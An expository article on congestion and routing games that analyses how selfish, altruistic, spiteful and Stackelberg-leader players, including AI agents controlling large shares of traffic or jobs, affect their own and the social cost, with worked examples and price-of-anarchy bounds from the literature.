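# Can one cooperative AI agent gain by weighing others' costs? Altruism and leadership in congestion games with few players

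## Shared resources, large players and the price of anarchy

Congestion games model situations in which several parties choose among shared resources, and each resource becomes slower or more expensive the more they use it. The oldest example is drivers choosing roads. Other examples are internet providers choosing links and contractors choosing machines. Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973, and computer scientists have since used them to measure how much a system loses when nobody coordinates the parties who share it. If the resources are network links and the parties send traffic across them, the model is called a routing game.

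Much of the classical theory concerns crowds of drivers, each too small to affect the traffic alone. A few AI systems that each control a large share of the traffic, or of the jobs in a data centre, are in a different position, because each one's choices change the congestion the others face and therefore what they do. Suppose a designer builds one such system to count the other players' costs as well as its own. The system may lose by holding back while the others take the space, but their reactions can also work in its favour, and theorists have built games in which they do. The question is when a lone cooperative agent ends up with a lower cost of its own than if it had been selfish, and when it only helps the others at its own expense. Answering it starts with how selfish players affect each other.

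### Costs, equilibria and kinds of player

A congestion game has players, resources and a cost function for each resource, which gives the cost per unit of use, c(X), when total use is X. This cost may be delay, money or a mixture, and it depends only on total use. If a player sends x of the X units over a resource, the resource adds x·c(X) to that player's own cost, the cost the player itself bears. The social cost is the sum of all players' own costs, so the resource adds X·c(X) to it.

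A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can lower its own cost by changing its choice while everyone else's stays fixed. Each player's choice is therefore the best one given what the others are doing now, but a different choice may be better once the others have adjusted to it.

Nonatomic players form a crowd in which each member is too small to affect congestion. Commuters are the standard example, and the AI version would be a million navigation assistants, each routing one car for its own owner. At a crowd's equilibrium, which traffic engineers call a Wardrop equilibrium, all routes in use between two points have the same cost, and no unused route has a lower one.

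Atomic players are large enough for their own choices to change congestion. Some are splittable, meaning they can divide their traffic. A fleet operator may send some of its cars over the bridge and the rest through the tunnel, and a scheduler may divide a batch of small jobs among several servers. *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks* (Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses, 2009) is mainly about freight companies, but it also applies the splittable model to route-guidance services, each of which steers a sizeable share of the cars on the road to minimise its own clients' total travel time. Other atomic players are unsplittable and have to put everything in one place, such as an agent with a single indivisible job or a data stream that must follow one path. The language-model agents in the repeated routing game of *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear,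 Guo and Johari, 2025) are unsplittable because each picks one route per round.

### How much selfishness can cost

The price of anarchy is the social cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. A value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium is socially optimal. Most of the clean results concern affine costs, where a unit of use costs aX + b, with a and b nonnegative.

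For crowds of drivers who each add negligible traffic, Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the price of anarchy with affine costs never exceeds 4/3. A two-road example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou reaches this bound. Drivers who together make up one unit of traffic choose between a road whose cost per unit equals its load and a road that always costs 1 per unit. Since the first road never costs more than 1, everybody takes it and the total cost is 1. Sending half the traffic down each road would reduce the total to 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75.

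Unsplittable players can do considerably worse. Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein (2005), in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, and, independently, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*, proved that the price of anarchy for players of equal size is exactly 5/2. The upper bound follows from the fact that no player at equilibrium would gain by switching to its route in the optimal allocation. Switching would add at most one user, the player itself, to each link on that route. So if a link carries X players at equilibrium and Y at the optimum, adding these conditions over all players shows that the equilibrium cost is at most the sum over links of Y(a(X + 1) + b). For whole numbers, Y(X + 1) is at most (5/3)Y² + (1/3)X². The equilibrium cost is therefore at most 5/3 of the optimal cost plus 1/3 of itself, which makes it at most 5/2 of the optimal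 cost. Awerbuch and colleagues also proved that the exact value rises to about 2.618 when players differ in size.

Three players are enough for the price of anarchy to reach 5/2. Suppose there are six resources, and the cost of a resource to each of its users equals its number of users. The players are arranged in a circle, and each has a home pair made up of one type A resource and one type B resource. A player can use either its home pair or the other two players' A resources together with the next player's B resource. If all three use their home pairs, each has a cost of 2. If all three choose the other option, every A resource has two users and every B resource has one, so each player's cost is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. No player can gain by switching back alone, because it would be the third user of its own A resource and the second user of its own B resource, and its cost would still be 5.

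Ties like this one occur in every game that attains the worst-case ratio. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, proved that every player in such a game is indifferent between its equilibrium choice and its choice in an optimal allocation. If players firmly prefer their equilibrium choices, the equilibrium must be fairly efficient. An arbitrarily small subsidy on the home pairs would break up the bad equilibrium above. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, reach a similar conclusion by studying learning. They find that the equilibria that make these bounds tight are unstable, and that players who adjust their behaviour gradually will almost never settle on them. They also show that the bounds depend on the assumption that a and b are not negative. Without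 it, a game with two players and two strategies each can have an unbounded price of anarchy, even if every cost the players could face is positive and rising. So 5/2 is best read as an upper bound, and it is a poor prediction of how inefficient play will be. The bound is also lower when a small number of players all share the same start and destination. Correa, de Jong and colleagues, in *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing*, put it at (5n − 2)/(2n + 1) for n such players, which is 1.6 for two.

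Researchers at first believed that the 4/3 bound for a crowd of small players also applied to large players who can split their traffic, and Awerbuch and colleagues still reported this as settled. Cominetti and colleagues found a counterexample and proved an upper bound of 3/2 for affine costs. For K players the bound is (3K + 1)/(2K + 2), which is 7/6 when there are two. The worst example they could construct had a price of anarchy of 1.343, which left a gap below 3/2. Roughgarden and Schoppmann (2015), in *Local smoothness and the price of anarchy in splittable congestion games*, later characterised the worst case in terms of the cost functions that a game allows.

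In the counterexample, a large player harms itself by optimising. A crowd and a single large player each have one unit of traffic, and both can use a common link whose cost per unit equals its load. The crowd's alternative costs 1.9 per unit and the large player's costs 2.8. If the large player behaved like a crowd, it would put its whole unit on the link, the other drivers would fill the link up to a load of 1.9, and the large player's cost would be 1.9. A selfish large player also considers that its last few cars slow down all its others. Moving a few to its alternative would reduce its cost if the crowd stayed put, but when it does so, more of the crowd moves onto the link. At equilibrium the large player has 0.9 on the link and 0.1 on the alternative, the load is still 1.9, and its cost is 1.99. The social cost is 3.89, compared with 3.80 if the large player acts as a crowd and 2.90 at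 the optimum.

Cominetti and colleagues considered whether a large player would foresee this and keep its full unit on the link. The player would be better off if it did, but this is not a Nash equilibrium. A player at equilibrium takes the others' traffic as fixed, and against fixed traffic it can lower its cost by withdrawing some of its own from the link. To be better off, the player would need some way to commit to keeping its full unit there.

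Steeper cost functions widen all these gaps. For cubic costs, the worst-case price of anarchy is about 1.9 for a crowd, while Cominetti and colleagues' upper bound for splittable players is 7.83. *Unilateral Altruism in Network Routing Games with Atomic Players* (Azad and Musacchio, 2011) describes a network on which a crowd routes itself optimally but two large players can do arbitrarily badly.

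### The shared road

A much less extreme example is easier to compute with. Two players, A and B, each have one unit of traffic, which they can split between two routes in any proportion. The first route costs X per unit when it carries X units in total, and the second always costs 1.5 per unit. In *The Price of Selfish Stackelberg Leadership in a Network Game*, Goldberg and Polpinit (2007) analyse a game with the same structure, in which two firms of slightly different size share one congestible link and one link of constant cost.

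Let A put a units on the road and B put b, so that X = a + b. A's own cost is

aX + 1.5(1 − a) = 1.5 − a(1.5 − a − b).

Moving a little more traffic onto the road changes this cost at the rate 2a + b − 1.5. A has no reason to move either way when the rate is zero, which happens at

a = (1.5 − b)/2.

This is A's reaction function, which gives its best choice for each choice of B's. B's is the same with the letters swapped, and the only pair that satisfies both is a = b = 0.5. The road then carries 1 unit, at a cost of 1 per unit. Each player's cost is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25, and the social cost is 2.5. Neither player can lower its cost by moving alone. For example, with B at 0.5, A's cost would rise to 1.26 if it put either 0.4 or 0.6 on the road.

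Players would also reach this equilibrium by responding to each other in turn. If A starts alone, it puts 0.75 on the road. B responds with 0.375, A cuts back to 0.5625, and B goes up to about 0.47. Each response is half as far from the equilibrium value of 0.5 as the one before it. Players would not settle in this way on the unstable equilibria behind the 5/2 bound.

The social cost, 3 − X(1.5 − X), depends only on X, the total on the road. It is lowest at X = 0.75, where it equals 2.4375. If the players share the road equally, each has 0.375 on it and a cost of about 1.219, which is better for both than 1.25. But selfish players would not keep to this split. With B at 0.375, A's best reply is 0.5625, which lowers A's cost to about 1.184 and raises B's to about 1.289.

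If a crowd with the same two units of traffic replaces the two players, drivers keep joining the road as long as its cost is below 1.5, so traffic on it rises to X = 1.5. Everyone then has a cost of 1.5 and the social cost is 3, the same as if the road did not exist.

The result is different again if the players are unsplittable, meaning each must send its whole unit one way. At either equilibrium without randomising, one player takes the road at a cost of 1 and the other takes the alternative at a cost of 1.5. The total of 2.5 is the lowest possible for two indivisible units, so selfishness adds nothing to the total beyond what indivisibility already adds. But the players' costs are unequal, and either player could be the one who gets the road.

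The splittable players have little to gain from cooperation. Their total cost at equilibrium is about 2.6 per cent above the optimum, and perfect cooperation on equal terms would save each of them about 0.03. The possible gain is larger when the alternative is more expensive, but it remains limited. At a price of 3 per unit, both players put all their traffic on the road and the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is 16/15, which Cominetti and colleagues proved to be the worst possible for two players of equal size with affine costs and a common start and destination. The case for building a cooperative agent in a game like this therefore cannot rest on recovering a large collective loss.

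### Why two large players do better than a crowd

Decision-makers differ in what they compare with the alternative's cost of 1.5. A driver in a crowd compares only the road's current cost, X. A large player compares X plus its own traffic on the road, because each unit it adds slows every unit it already has there. A planner compares 2X, because it counts the delay to everybody's traffic.

| Who decides | Traffic joins the road until this equals 1.5 | Traffic on the road | Social cost |
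|---|---|---|---|
| A planner | 2X | 0.75 | 2.4375 |
| Two large selfish players | X + the player's own share | 1 | 2.5 |
| A crowd | X | 1.5 | 3 |

At the two-player equilibrium, each player has half of the road's traffic, so it takes into account half of the delay it causes. It does this only to protect its own cars, but the other player's cars also benefit.

Cominetti and colleagues proved that this holds on any network if all players have equal traffic and the same start and destination. As the same traffic is divided among more players, the equilibrium then gets worse or stays equally good, but it is never worse than the crowd's. Their proof shows that the equilibrium minimises a weighted mixture of the social cost and the quantity that a crowd's equilibrium minimises. With one player, only the social cost counts, and each added player increases the weight on the other quantity. In the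 example here, four players sharing the two units of traffic would put 1.2 units on the road, at a social cost of 2.64.

The proviso about equal players matters. In the earlier counterexample, the large player considered the delay to its own cars. This was a mistake because the other drivers on the link ignored the delay they caused and moved into whatever space it left. A large player's self-restraint helps when the others also restrain themselves. Otherwise, its effect depends on how they respond.

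### The same game as a Cournot duopoly

A's own cost is 1.5 − a(1.5 − X). The first term, 1.5, is A's cost if it stays off the road. The second, a(1.5 − X), is what A saves by using the road, which is the amount of traffic A puts on it times how much less the road costs than the alternative. A cannot change the first term, so minimising its cost is the same as maximising its saving.

Economists have studied that expression since 1838, when Antoine Augustin Cournot described firms that sell the same good and each decide how much to produce. The price falls as their total output, X, rises. If the price less the unit cost of production is 1.5 − X, a firm that produces a units makes a profit of a(1.5 − X), which is the same as the road user's saving. Traffic on the road corresponds to output, and the saving per unit of traffic corresponds to the profit margin. The road model also limits each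 player to one unit of traffic, but this limit has no effect because neither player's best reply exceeds 0.75.

Each of the three outcomes on the road has a counterpart in the market. Two selfish players correspond to a Cournot duopoly, with an output of 0.5 each and a joint profit of 0.5. The crowd corresponds to perfect competition, in which firms keep entering until the margin is gone. The planner's solution corresponds to a cartel that holds output down to 0.75 and makes the largest possible joint profit, 0.5625. Competition authorities break up cartels because cartels harm their customers. The road has no customers, so only the players' savings count towards the social cost, and conduct that would be collusion in a market is the efficient use of the road.

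The match also holds beyond two players and one road. *Equilibrium Computation in Resource Allocation Games* (2016) shows how, in general, to translate Cournot competition in several markets, with straight-line prices and quadratic production costs, into splittable congestion games where each unit of traffic uses a single resource. Payoffs stay the same up to constants, so the equilibria are the same. *Computing Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games with Convex Costs* (2018) extends the translation to markets where the price falls ever faster as output grows, which correspond to roads whose costs curve upwards.

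Results about duopolists also apply to the shared road, including evidence about AI agents. Yao, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had language-model agents play a Cournot game, which is mathematically the same as the shared-road game when the numbers are chosen suitably. The most useful result to carry over is the reaction function. In a duopoly of this kind, when one firm cuts its output, its rival's best reply is to raise its own by half as much. On the road, a player that removes 0.1 units of its traffic can expect the other to add 0.05.

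## What it means to weigh other players' costs

An altruistic player counts the costs it causes to others, and the altruism weight, θ, says how heavily. A player with weight θ treats each unit of another player's cost as θ units of its own. If A and B have own costs C_A and C_B, then A makes the choice that minimises

C_A + θC_B.

With more players, θ multiplies the sum of all the others' costs. A selfish player has θ = 0. A player with θ = 1 is an equal-weight altruist and minimises the social cost given what the others do. A player with a negative θ is spiteful.

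This sum is A's objective, the quantity its designer built it to minimise. A's own cost is still C_A alone, and the two can move in opposite directions. On the shared road, A's reaction function becomes

a = (1.5 − (1 + θ)b)/2.

Suppose B has 0.5 units on the road. If A is selfish, it also puts 0.5 there, and each has a cost of 1.25. If A instead gives B's cost the same weight as its own, it puts only 0.25 there. This raises A's cost to about 1.31 and lowers B's to 1.125, so the sum of the two costs, which A is now minimizing, falls from 2.5 to 2.4375. Altruism therefore leaves A worse off, at least until B reacts.

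Papers write the weight in different ways. One common form puts β on the others' costs and 1 − β on the player's own. Dividing by 1 − β gives θ = β/(1 − β), so β = 1/3 means θ = 1/2, and β = 1/2 means equal weight. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) puts a weight α on the social cost and 1 − α on the player's own cost. Because the social cost includes the player's own cost, that cost has a total weight of 1, and α is the same as θ.

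### Reciprocity, fairness, spite and obedience

People in experiments often behave in ways that selfishness does not explain. In *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hoefer and Skopalik list fairness, reciprocity and spite alongside altruism among the explanations researchers have offered. An engineer could build any of these into an agent, and they lead to different behaviour on the shared road.

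A reciprocal player responds to how the other behaves. It might keep to 0.375 units as long as B does the same, and go back to 0.5 when B takes more. An equal-weight altruist instead takes less when B takes more, withdrawing 0.1 units if B adds 0.1 so that the total stays at 0.75. The weight θ can be defined without an account of what players believe about each other. Formal models of reciprocity need such an account, as Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues point out in *Robust Price of Anarchy for Atomic Games with Altruistic Players*.

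A fair-minded player cares about the gap between the costs. When traffic is unsplittable, only one player gets the lower-cost road. An equal-weight altruist does not mind who gets it, since the total is the same either way, but a fair-minded player would want to take turns.

A spiteful player will accept a higher cost to itself in order to raise the other player's cost. With θ = −1, A puts 0.75 on the road when B puts 0.5 there. Compared with the selfish choice, this raises A's cost by about 0.06 and B's by twice as much.

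An obedient player does what a planner tells it, even if the instruction is harmful. If the planner tells it to put 0.375 on the road, it does so even when B has taken 0.5, whereas an equal-weight altruist would drop to 0.25.

### When everybody is altruistic

On the shared road, a group of altruists does better than a group of selfish players, as one would expect. If both players have the same θ, each puts 1.5/(3 + θ) on the road at equilibrium.

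| θ of both players | Traffic each puts on the road | Own cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.6 | 1.32 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.429 | 1.224 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 1.219 |

Raising θ from 0 to 0.5 achieves about four fifths of the possible saving. Milchtaich (2021), in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, proved that in every splittable game with affine costs, the social cost at equilibrium falls or stays the same as the players' common θ rises from −1 to 1. The price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 + θ) + 1/2. This bound falls from 3/2 for selfish players (θ = 0) to 1 for equal-weight altruists (θ = 1).

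For unsplittable players with affine costs, by contrast, the worst-case price of anarchy is (5 + 4θ)/(2 + θ), which rises from 5/2 at θ = 0 to 3 at θ = 1. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues first proved this bound in 2010 for pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises. Chen and colleagues extended it to randomised play and to players who learn over many rounds, and found a three-player game that reaches the bound exactly.

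That game is the earlier circle of three players, except that a type A resource now costs each user (1 + θ) times its number of users. At θ = 1, if all players use their home pairs (one resource of each type), each has a cost of 2 + 1 = 3, for a total of 9. If they all use the other option (two type A resources and one type B), each has a cost of 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, for a total of 27.

A selfish player would leave this second arrangement, because returning to its home pair while the others stayed put would cut its own cost from 9 to 8. An equal-weight altruist also counts the others' costs. Its return would add 5 to their costs on its home pair and take 4 off their costs on the resources it leaves. Their total cost would rise by 1, which is as much as the altruist would save, so it has no reason to move. Concern for the others therefore keeps each player in an arrangement that costs them all three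 times as much as necessary.

The general reason is that an altruist, like any player at equilibrium, compares only the outcomes it can reach by moving alone. If leaving a bad arrangement requires several players to move, the first to move may raise the others' costs, and the more it cares about them, the less willing it is to move. More arrangements therefore tend to be stable among altruists than among selfish players, including good ones. Chen and colleagues proved that the *best* equilibrium has a cost of at most 2/(1 + θ) times the optimum, a bound that falls from 2 to 1 as θ goes from 0 to 1.

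The figure of 3 is no better as a prediction than 5/2 was. The three altruists are indifferent about moving. If one of them did go home, the total would stay at 27, but the second would then prefer to follow, reducing it to 21, and the third would reduce it to 9. Milchtaich raises another problem with reading the formula as an effect of altruism, which is that each value is a maximum over a family of games, and different games may attain the maximum at different values of θ. In the example, the costs of the type A resources depend on θ. So the rise from 5/2 to 3 does not show that any particular group would do worse by becoming more altruistic.

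Altruism can still create a bad equilibrium in a fixed game, even without a tie. Milchtaich gives an example with two players and four resources. Each player uses either resource 1 alone or any two of resources 2, 3 and 4. With t users, the cost to each is t + 9 on resource 1, t + 2.5 on resource 2, and 2t + 1 on resources 3 and 4. In the best arrangement, both players use resource 2, one also uses 3 and the other also uses 4, for a total cost of 15. Suppose instead that one player uses resource 1, at a cost of 10, and the other uses 3 and 4, at a cost of 6. The first player could reduce its cost by 1.5 by switching to 2 and 3, but this would raise the other's cost by 2, so it stays on resource 1 if θ is above 0.75. A selfish player would switch. The total cost of this bad equilibrium is only 16, however, and the best arrangement remains an equilibrium at every θ from 0 to 1, so players who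 started there and gradually became more altruistic would have no reason to leave.

### Where one player's move is enough

The trend reverses in symmetric games where each player picks a single resource, such as identical jobs choosing among machines open to all of them. For pure equilibria with affine costs, Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy is 4/(3 + θ), which falls from 4/3 to 1 as θ rises from 0 to 1.

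An example with two players and two machines shows where this formula comes from. The first machine costs each user its number of users, and the second always costs 2 + θ. If both players use the first, each has a cost of 2 and the total is 4. Moving to the second would raise a player's own cost by θ and lower the other player's by 1, which the mover counts as θ. Each player is therefore indifferent to moving, so both staying is an equilibrium. If one did move, the total would be 3 + θ. The more altruistic the players are, the more the second machine must cost to keep them both on the first, and the less they lose by staying there.

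In these games, whenever the loads are not optimal, some machine has too many jobs and another has too few, so a single player can lower the social cost by moving. Milchtaich identified a broader class of games with this feature. In them, players can get from any set of loads to any other by moving one at a time, without the load on any resource overshooting its final value. If the amount that one more user adds to the social cost also never falls as a resource fills up, then more altruism never raises the social cost at a pure equilibrium, and equal-weight altruists always reach the optimum.

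Players lose the benefit of weighing each other's costs when they randomise. If n players each choose at random among n identical machines, and each player's cost is the number of players on their machine, the expected total cost is 2n − 1, compared with n if each machine had one player. Chen and colleagues showed that this random choice remains an equilibrium whatever the players' altruism weights. Altruism may therefore help little when agents cannot tell who should use which machine.

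### Whether the players settle at all

These comparisons assume an equilibrium, and a mixture of altruists and selfish players may not have a pure one. Hoefer and Skopalik give an example with two identical machines, three selfish players and one equal-weight altruist. Each user of a machine has a cost of 4, 8, 9 or 11 when the machine has one, two, three or four users. With two players on each machine, the total cost is 32. The altruist switches machines because this lowers the total to 27 + 4 = 31. A selfish player on the crowded machine then has a cost of 9 and switches to reduce it to 8. This puts two players on each machine again, and the altruist moves again.

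The cycle depends on the odd shape of the costs, which jump with the second user and then level off. If every player has the same θ, a pure equilibrium always exists. The proof uses a potential, a quantity that changes by exactly as much as the objective of whichever player moves. Each switch that lowers a player's objective also lowers the potential, so players who switch one at a time must eventually stop, because there are only finitely many arrangements. Hoefer and Skopalik proved that affine costs guarantee a pure equilibrium even when players have different weights. With quadratic costs on a network, a pure equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast general method.

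### Stable and unstable equilibria

*Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) studies what happens when everyone's θ rises gradually and the equilibrium shifts with it. It proves that in symmetric games this can lower the players' payoffs only if the equilibria along the way are not stable.

His notion of stability concerns only incentives and assumes nothing about how players learn. Suppose everyone uses the equilibrium strategy, and then the players switch one at a time to a nearby alternative. At a Nash equilibrium, the first player to switch cannot gain. Stability requires that, for every nearby alternative, players lose on average from switching over the whole sequence. Gains and losses here are changes in the players' objectives, including the altruistic part. When the players are not interchangeable, the average also covers every order in which they could switch.

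When two players each choose a single number, such as an amount of traffic or output, the equilibrium is usually stable if the slope of the reaction function there is less than 1 and unstable if it is more than 1. Let the slope be s, and suppose that a slightly higher θ lowers each player's best reply by a small amount δ. At the new equilibrium, each player's choice has changed by −δ/(1 − s), so both use less if s is below 1 and more if s is above 1.

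Milchtaich constructed a Cournot duopoly with two equilibria, using a demand curve bent so that each firm's best reply rises with the other's output. A little altruism raises profits at the stable equilibrium, where output is low, and reduces them at the unstable one, where output is high. On the shared road, the slope of the best reply is −(1 + θ)/2, which is negative for any θ above −1, so the equilibrium is stable and shared altruism helps.

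Learning does not guarantee that agents will leave the unstable equilibria at which altruism does harm, because stability under a particular learning process can differ from Milchtaich's kind. He shows that altruism can make everyone worse off even at equilibria that are stable under the replicator dynamics, a standard model in which strategies that do better than average become more common.

### From a group of altruists to a single one

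In all of Milchtaich's results, θ is a norm that the whole group shares, and he notes that the model is not suited to studying how one individual's attitude affects its own success. When identical players share a norm and behave alike, each bears an equal part of the social cost, so anything that lowers the social cost helps every member. A lone altruist among selfish players is not guaranteed to benefit in this way.

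Chen and colleagues have results for mixed groups. In the games where each player picks one machine, if a fraction p of the players are equal-weight altruists and the rest are selfish, the price of anarchy is at most (4 − 2p)/(3 − p), a bound that falls as p grows. For unsplittable players in general, their bound is 7 for such a mixture, compared with 3 for a group of only equal-weight altruists. Both mixed-group bounds are on the social cost, and the altruists' own costs could rise while the total falls.

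If both players on the shared road go from θ = 0 to θ = 1, they both gain, because each benefits from the other's restraint. If only A changes, B keeps its selfish reaction function, and A's own cost depends on how B uses the space A leaves.

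## Two kinds of leader: one that serves the group and one that serves itself

If A knows B's reaction function, it can predict how B will use whatever space A leaves, and then decide how much to leave. To benefit from this, A has to choose first, and B has to treat A's choice as final. Economists call B the follower and A the Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a duopoly in which one firm sets its output before the other.

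Researchers have studied two kinds of leader in congestion games. A benevolent leader minimises the social cost. It is usually a network manager who controls part of the traffic and wants to limit the harm the rest causes. A selfish leader minimises its own cost, as von Stackelberg's firm did. Marchesi, Castiglioni and Gatti (2019) study the selfish kind in *Leadership in Congestion Games* and call the two settings fundamentally different.

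Some papers also use "leader" for an authority that has no traffic of its own. For example, *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* (Masiha, Elahi and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for setting tolls or capacities so that a crowd settles into a better equilibrium. *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games* (Swamy) studies tolls alongside benevolent routing. An authority that only sets tolls has no congestion cost of its own, so the relevant leaders here are those that send traffic.

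A benevolent leader has the same objective as an equal-weight altruist, but it accounts for how the other players will react, while the altruist takes their traffic as fixed.

### Routing for the benefit of the group

*Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, 2010) traces the idea of benevolent leadership to Korilis, Lazar and Orda, who in the 1990s worked out when a leader can bring a network to its social optimum. Tim Roughgarden then studied what a leader can achieve when it controls only a share s of the traffic and a crowd controls the rest. Finding the leader's best allocation is NP-hard even for parallel links with affine costs, so he analysed simple rules that are quick to compute, the best known of which is Largest Latency First.

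Under this rule, the leader first computes the socially optimal allocation of all the traffic, including the crowd's. It then ranks the links by the delay each unit of traffic would face in that allocation. It fills the slowest link up to its optimal load, then the next slowest, and so on until its own traffic runs out. The leader takes the slow links because the optimal allocation puts some traffic there, and selfish drivers will not choose those links on their own.

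Suppose two units of traffic can use three parallel links, which cost X, X + 1 and 2 per unit, where X is the load on the link. A crowd would put 1.5 units on the first link and 0.5 on the second, at a cost of 1.5 per unit and a total of 3. The optimal loads are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, at costs per unit of 1, 1.5 and 2, for a total of 2.75. A leader with 0.75 units puts 0.5 on the third link and its remaining 0.25 on the second. The other 1.25 units all take the first link, at a cost of 1.25 per unit. The total is 2.875, halfway to the optimum. The crowd's cost has fallen from 1.5 to 1.25 per unit, while the leader's has risen from 1.5 to an average of 1.75.

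Roughgarden proved that on parallel links this rule keeps the social cost to at most 4/(3 + s) times the optimum if costs are affine, and at most 1/s times the optimum for any costs that never fall as load rises. Both bounds are tight. Without a leader, there is no bound for the more general class of costs.

The 1/s bound has a short proof, a special case of an argument Bonifaci and colleagues use for larger networks. Let the total traffic be 1, and let L be the lowest per-unit cost at the optimum among the links the leader uses. The leader's share alone would cost at least sL at the optimum, so the optimal total cost is at least sL.

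If the followers filled the places that the optimum leaves for them, none of their links would cost more than L. On parallel links, the followers' cost per unit at equilibrium is never higher than the worst-off follower's would be in any other arrangement of the same followers. Each follower's cost is therefore at most L, and their combined cost is at most (1 − s)L, or (1 − s)/s times the optimal total.

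The leader's links cost no more than they would at the optimum, so the leader's cost is at most the optimal total. Adding the two parts gives a bound of 1/s times the optimal total. The proof guarantees little for the leader, because its limit on the leader's cost is as high as all players' combined cost at the optimum.

### How much traffic the leader needs

A leader that controls little traffic may achieve nothing. Suppose the two units of traffic in the shared-road example belong to a crowd, which puts 1.5 units on the road and 0.5 on the alternative. A leader then takes control of some of this traffic and sends its whole share to the alternative. If its share is 0.5 units or less, drivers who were on the alternative move to the road and bring it back to 1.5 units. The leader needs more than 0.5 units, a quarter of the total, to reduce traffic on the road.

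Sharma and Williamson (2009), in *Stackelberg thresholds in network routing games or the value of altruism*, studied the least traffic a leader needs to control in order to reduce the social cost. For parallel links with linear costs, they proved that this threshold is the smallest load, at the crowd's equilibrium, on any link that would carry more traffic at the optimum. In the example, the alternative is the only such link and carries 0.5 at equilibrium, so the threshold is 0.5. In Pigou's two-road example, nobody uses the slower road at equilibrium, so the threshold is zero and a leader with any amount of traffic can help.

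The shared-road example with a leader who controls exactly a quarter of the traffic also shows why the 4/(3 + s) bound is tight. The social cost is 3 and the optimum is 2.4375, so the ratio is 4/3.25, or about 1.23. The bound is therefore reached in a game where the leader has no effect. To reach the optimum, the leader would need to control 1.25 units, or 62.5 per cent of the traffic, leaving only 0.75 units to use the road.

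The "value of altruism" in Sharma and Williamson's title is its value to the system. The threshold does not depend on the burden on the altruistic traffic itself.

### What benevolence costs the leader

A benevolent leader does not face this threshold against a single large follower. Goldberg and Polpinit describe how a leader can bring two players to the optimum on parallel links with affine costs. In the simplest case, where the follower would use all the links that the optimum uses, the leader spreads its traffic so that it raises the cost of each of these links by the same amount. The follower then compares the links as if it had the network to itself, and spreads its own traffic efficiently. The combined allocation is also optimal.

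On the shared road, this means that A leaves the road entirely. The alternative always costs 1.5, so A cannot raise its cost, and to keep the two increases equal A must not raise the road's cost either. The same answer follows from B's reaction function, b = (1.5 − a)/2. The total on the road is

X = a + (1.5 − a)/2 = 0.75 + a/2,

and it equals the optimal 0.75 only if a = 0. B then puts 0.75 on the road. A's cost rises from 1.25 to 1.5, B's falls from 1.25 to about 0.94, and the social cost falls from 2.5 to 2.4375. A bears an extra 0.25 in order to save the group 0.0625.

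If B's unit of traffic belongs to a crowd instead, all of it takes the road while the load is below 1.5. A selfish A would put 0.25 on the road and have a cost of about 1.44, and the crowd's cost would be 1.25. A benevolent A again stays off, which raises its own cost by about 0.06 and lowers the crowd's by 0.25. Benevolence therefore adds less to A's cost than it did when B was a single player, and it helps the others more.

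The leader can do better when the others are stuck in a bad equilibrium. In the circle of three unsplittable players, each had a cost of 5 when a cost of 2 was possible. If one of them commits to its home pair, its cost stays at 5 at first, but going home is now strictly better for each of the others, whatever the third player does. Both go home, and everyone's cost falls to 2. A benevolent leader gains here because all three players prefer the same outcome and needed only one of them to move first. On the shared road, the leader and the follower compete for the same space.

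Dimitris Fotakis extended the theory of benevolent leadership to unsplittable players in *Stackelberg Strategies for Atomic Congestion Games*. On parallel links, Largest Latency First still keeps the social cost to at most 1/s times the optimum. For affine costs on general networks, he proved upper and lower bounds for Largest Latency First and for a randomised version of Scale, a rule in which the leader sends the fraction s of the optimal traffic along every route. *On Stackelberg Strategies in Affine Congestion Games* later gave the exact price of anarchy under Largest Latency First and improved the upper bound for Scale.

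### Networks on which no leader can help enough

The guarantees depend on the shape of the network. For a crowd with the same start and destination, Swamy proved a bound of 1 + 1/s on series-parallel networks, which are built by joining links end to end or side by side. Roughgarden had asked whether a bound depending only on s holds for every network. Bonifaci and colleagues proved that none does, even if the leader controls 99 per cent of the traffic.

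In the simplest version of the construction, a main stream of traffic has to pass through k links in a row, which cost nothing if only the main stream uses them. Each of k small groups of drivers can use either a private link with a constant cost of 1 or one of the main stream's links, whose cost rises to 1 when the whole group is there. Selfish drivers choose the main stream's link because it never costs them more than 1. They save little or nothing, but each group slows the entire main stream.

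The leader can hold back only the drivers it controls. If it controls half of all the traffic, the main stream's cost is still about k/3 per unit. The main stream is a quarter of the traffic, so the social cost is at least about k/12, while the optimum is at most 0.75. The ratio between them therefore grows without bound as k increases. A more elaborate version of the network gives all the traffic a common start and destination. According to the paper, the construction also works for large players, whether or not they can split their traffic across routes.

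The result holds only for large networks with steep costs. Largest Latency First still has a bound on a network of fixed size, but that bound grows with the number of junctions and links. With affine costs, a crowd's price of anarchy is at most 4/3 anyway. Correa and Stier-Moses proved that a leader does not make the worst case worse as long as it never sends more traffic over a link than that link carries at the optimum.

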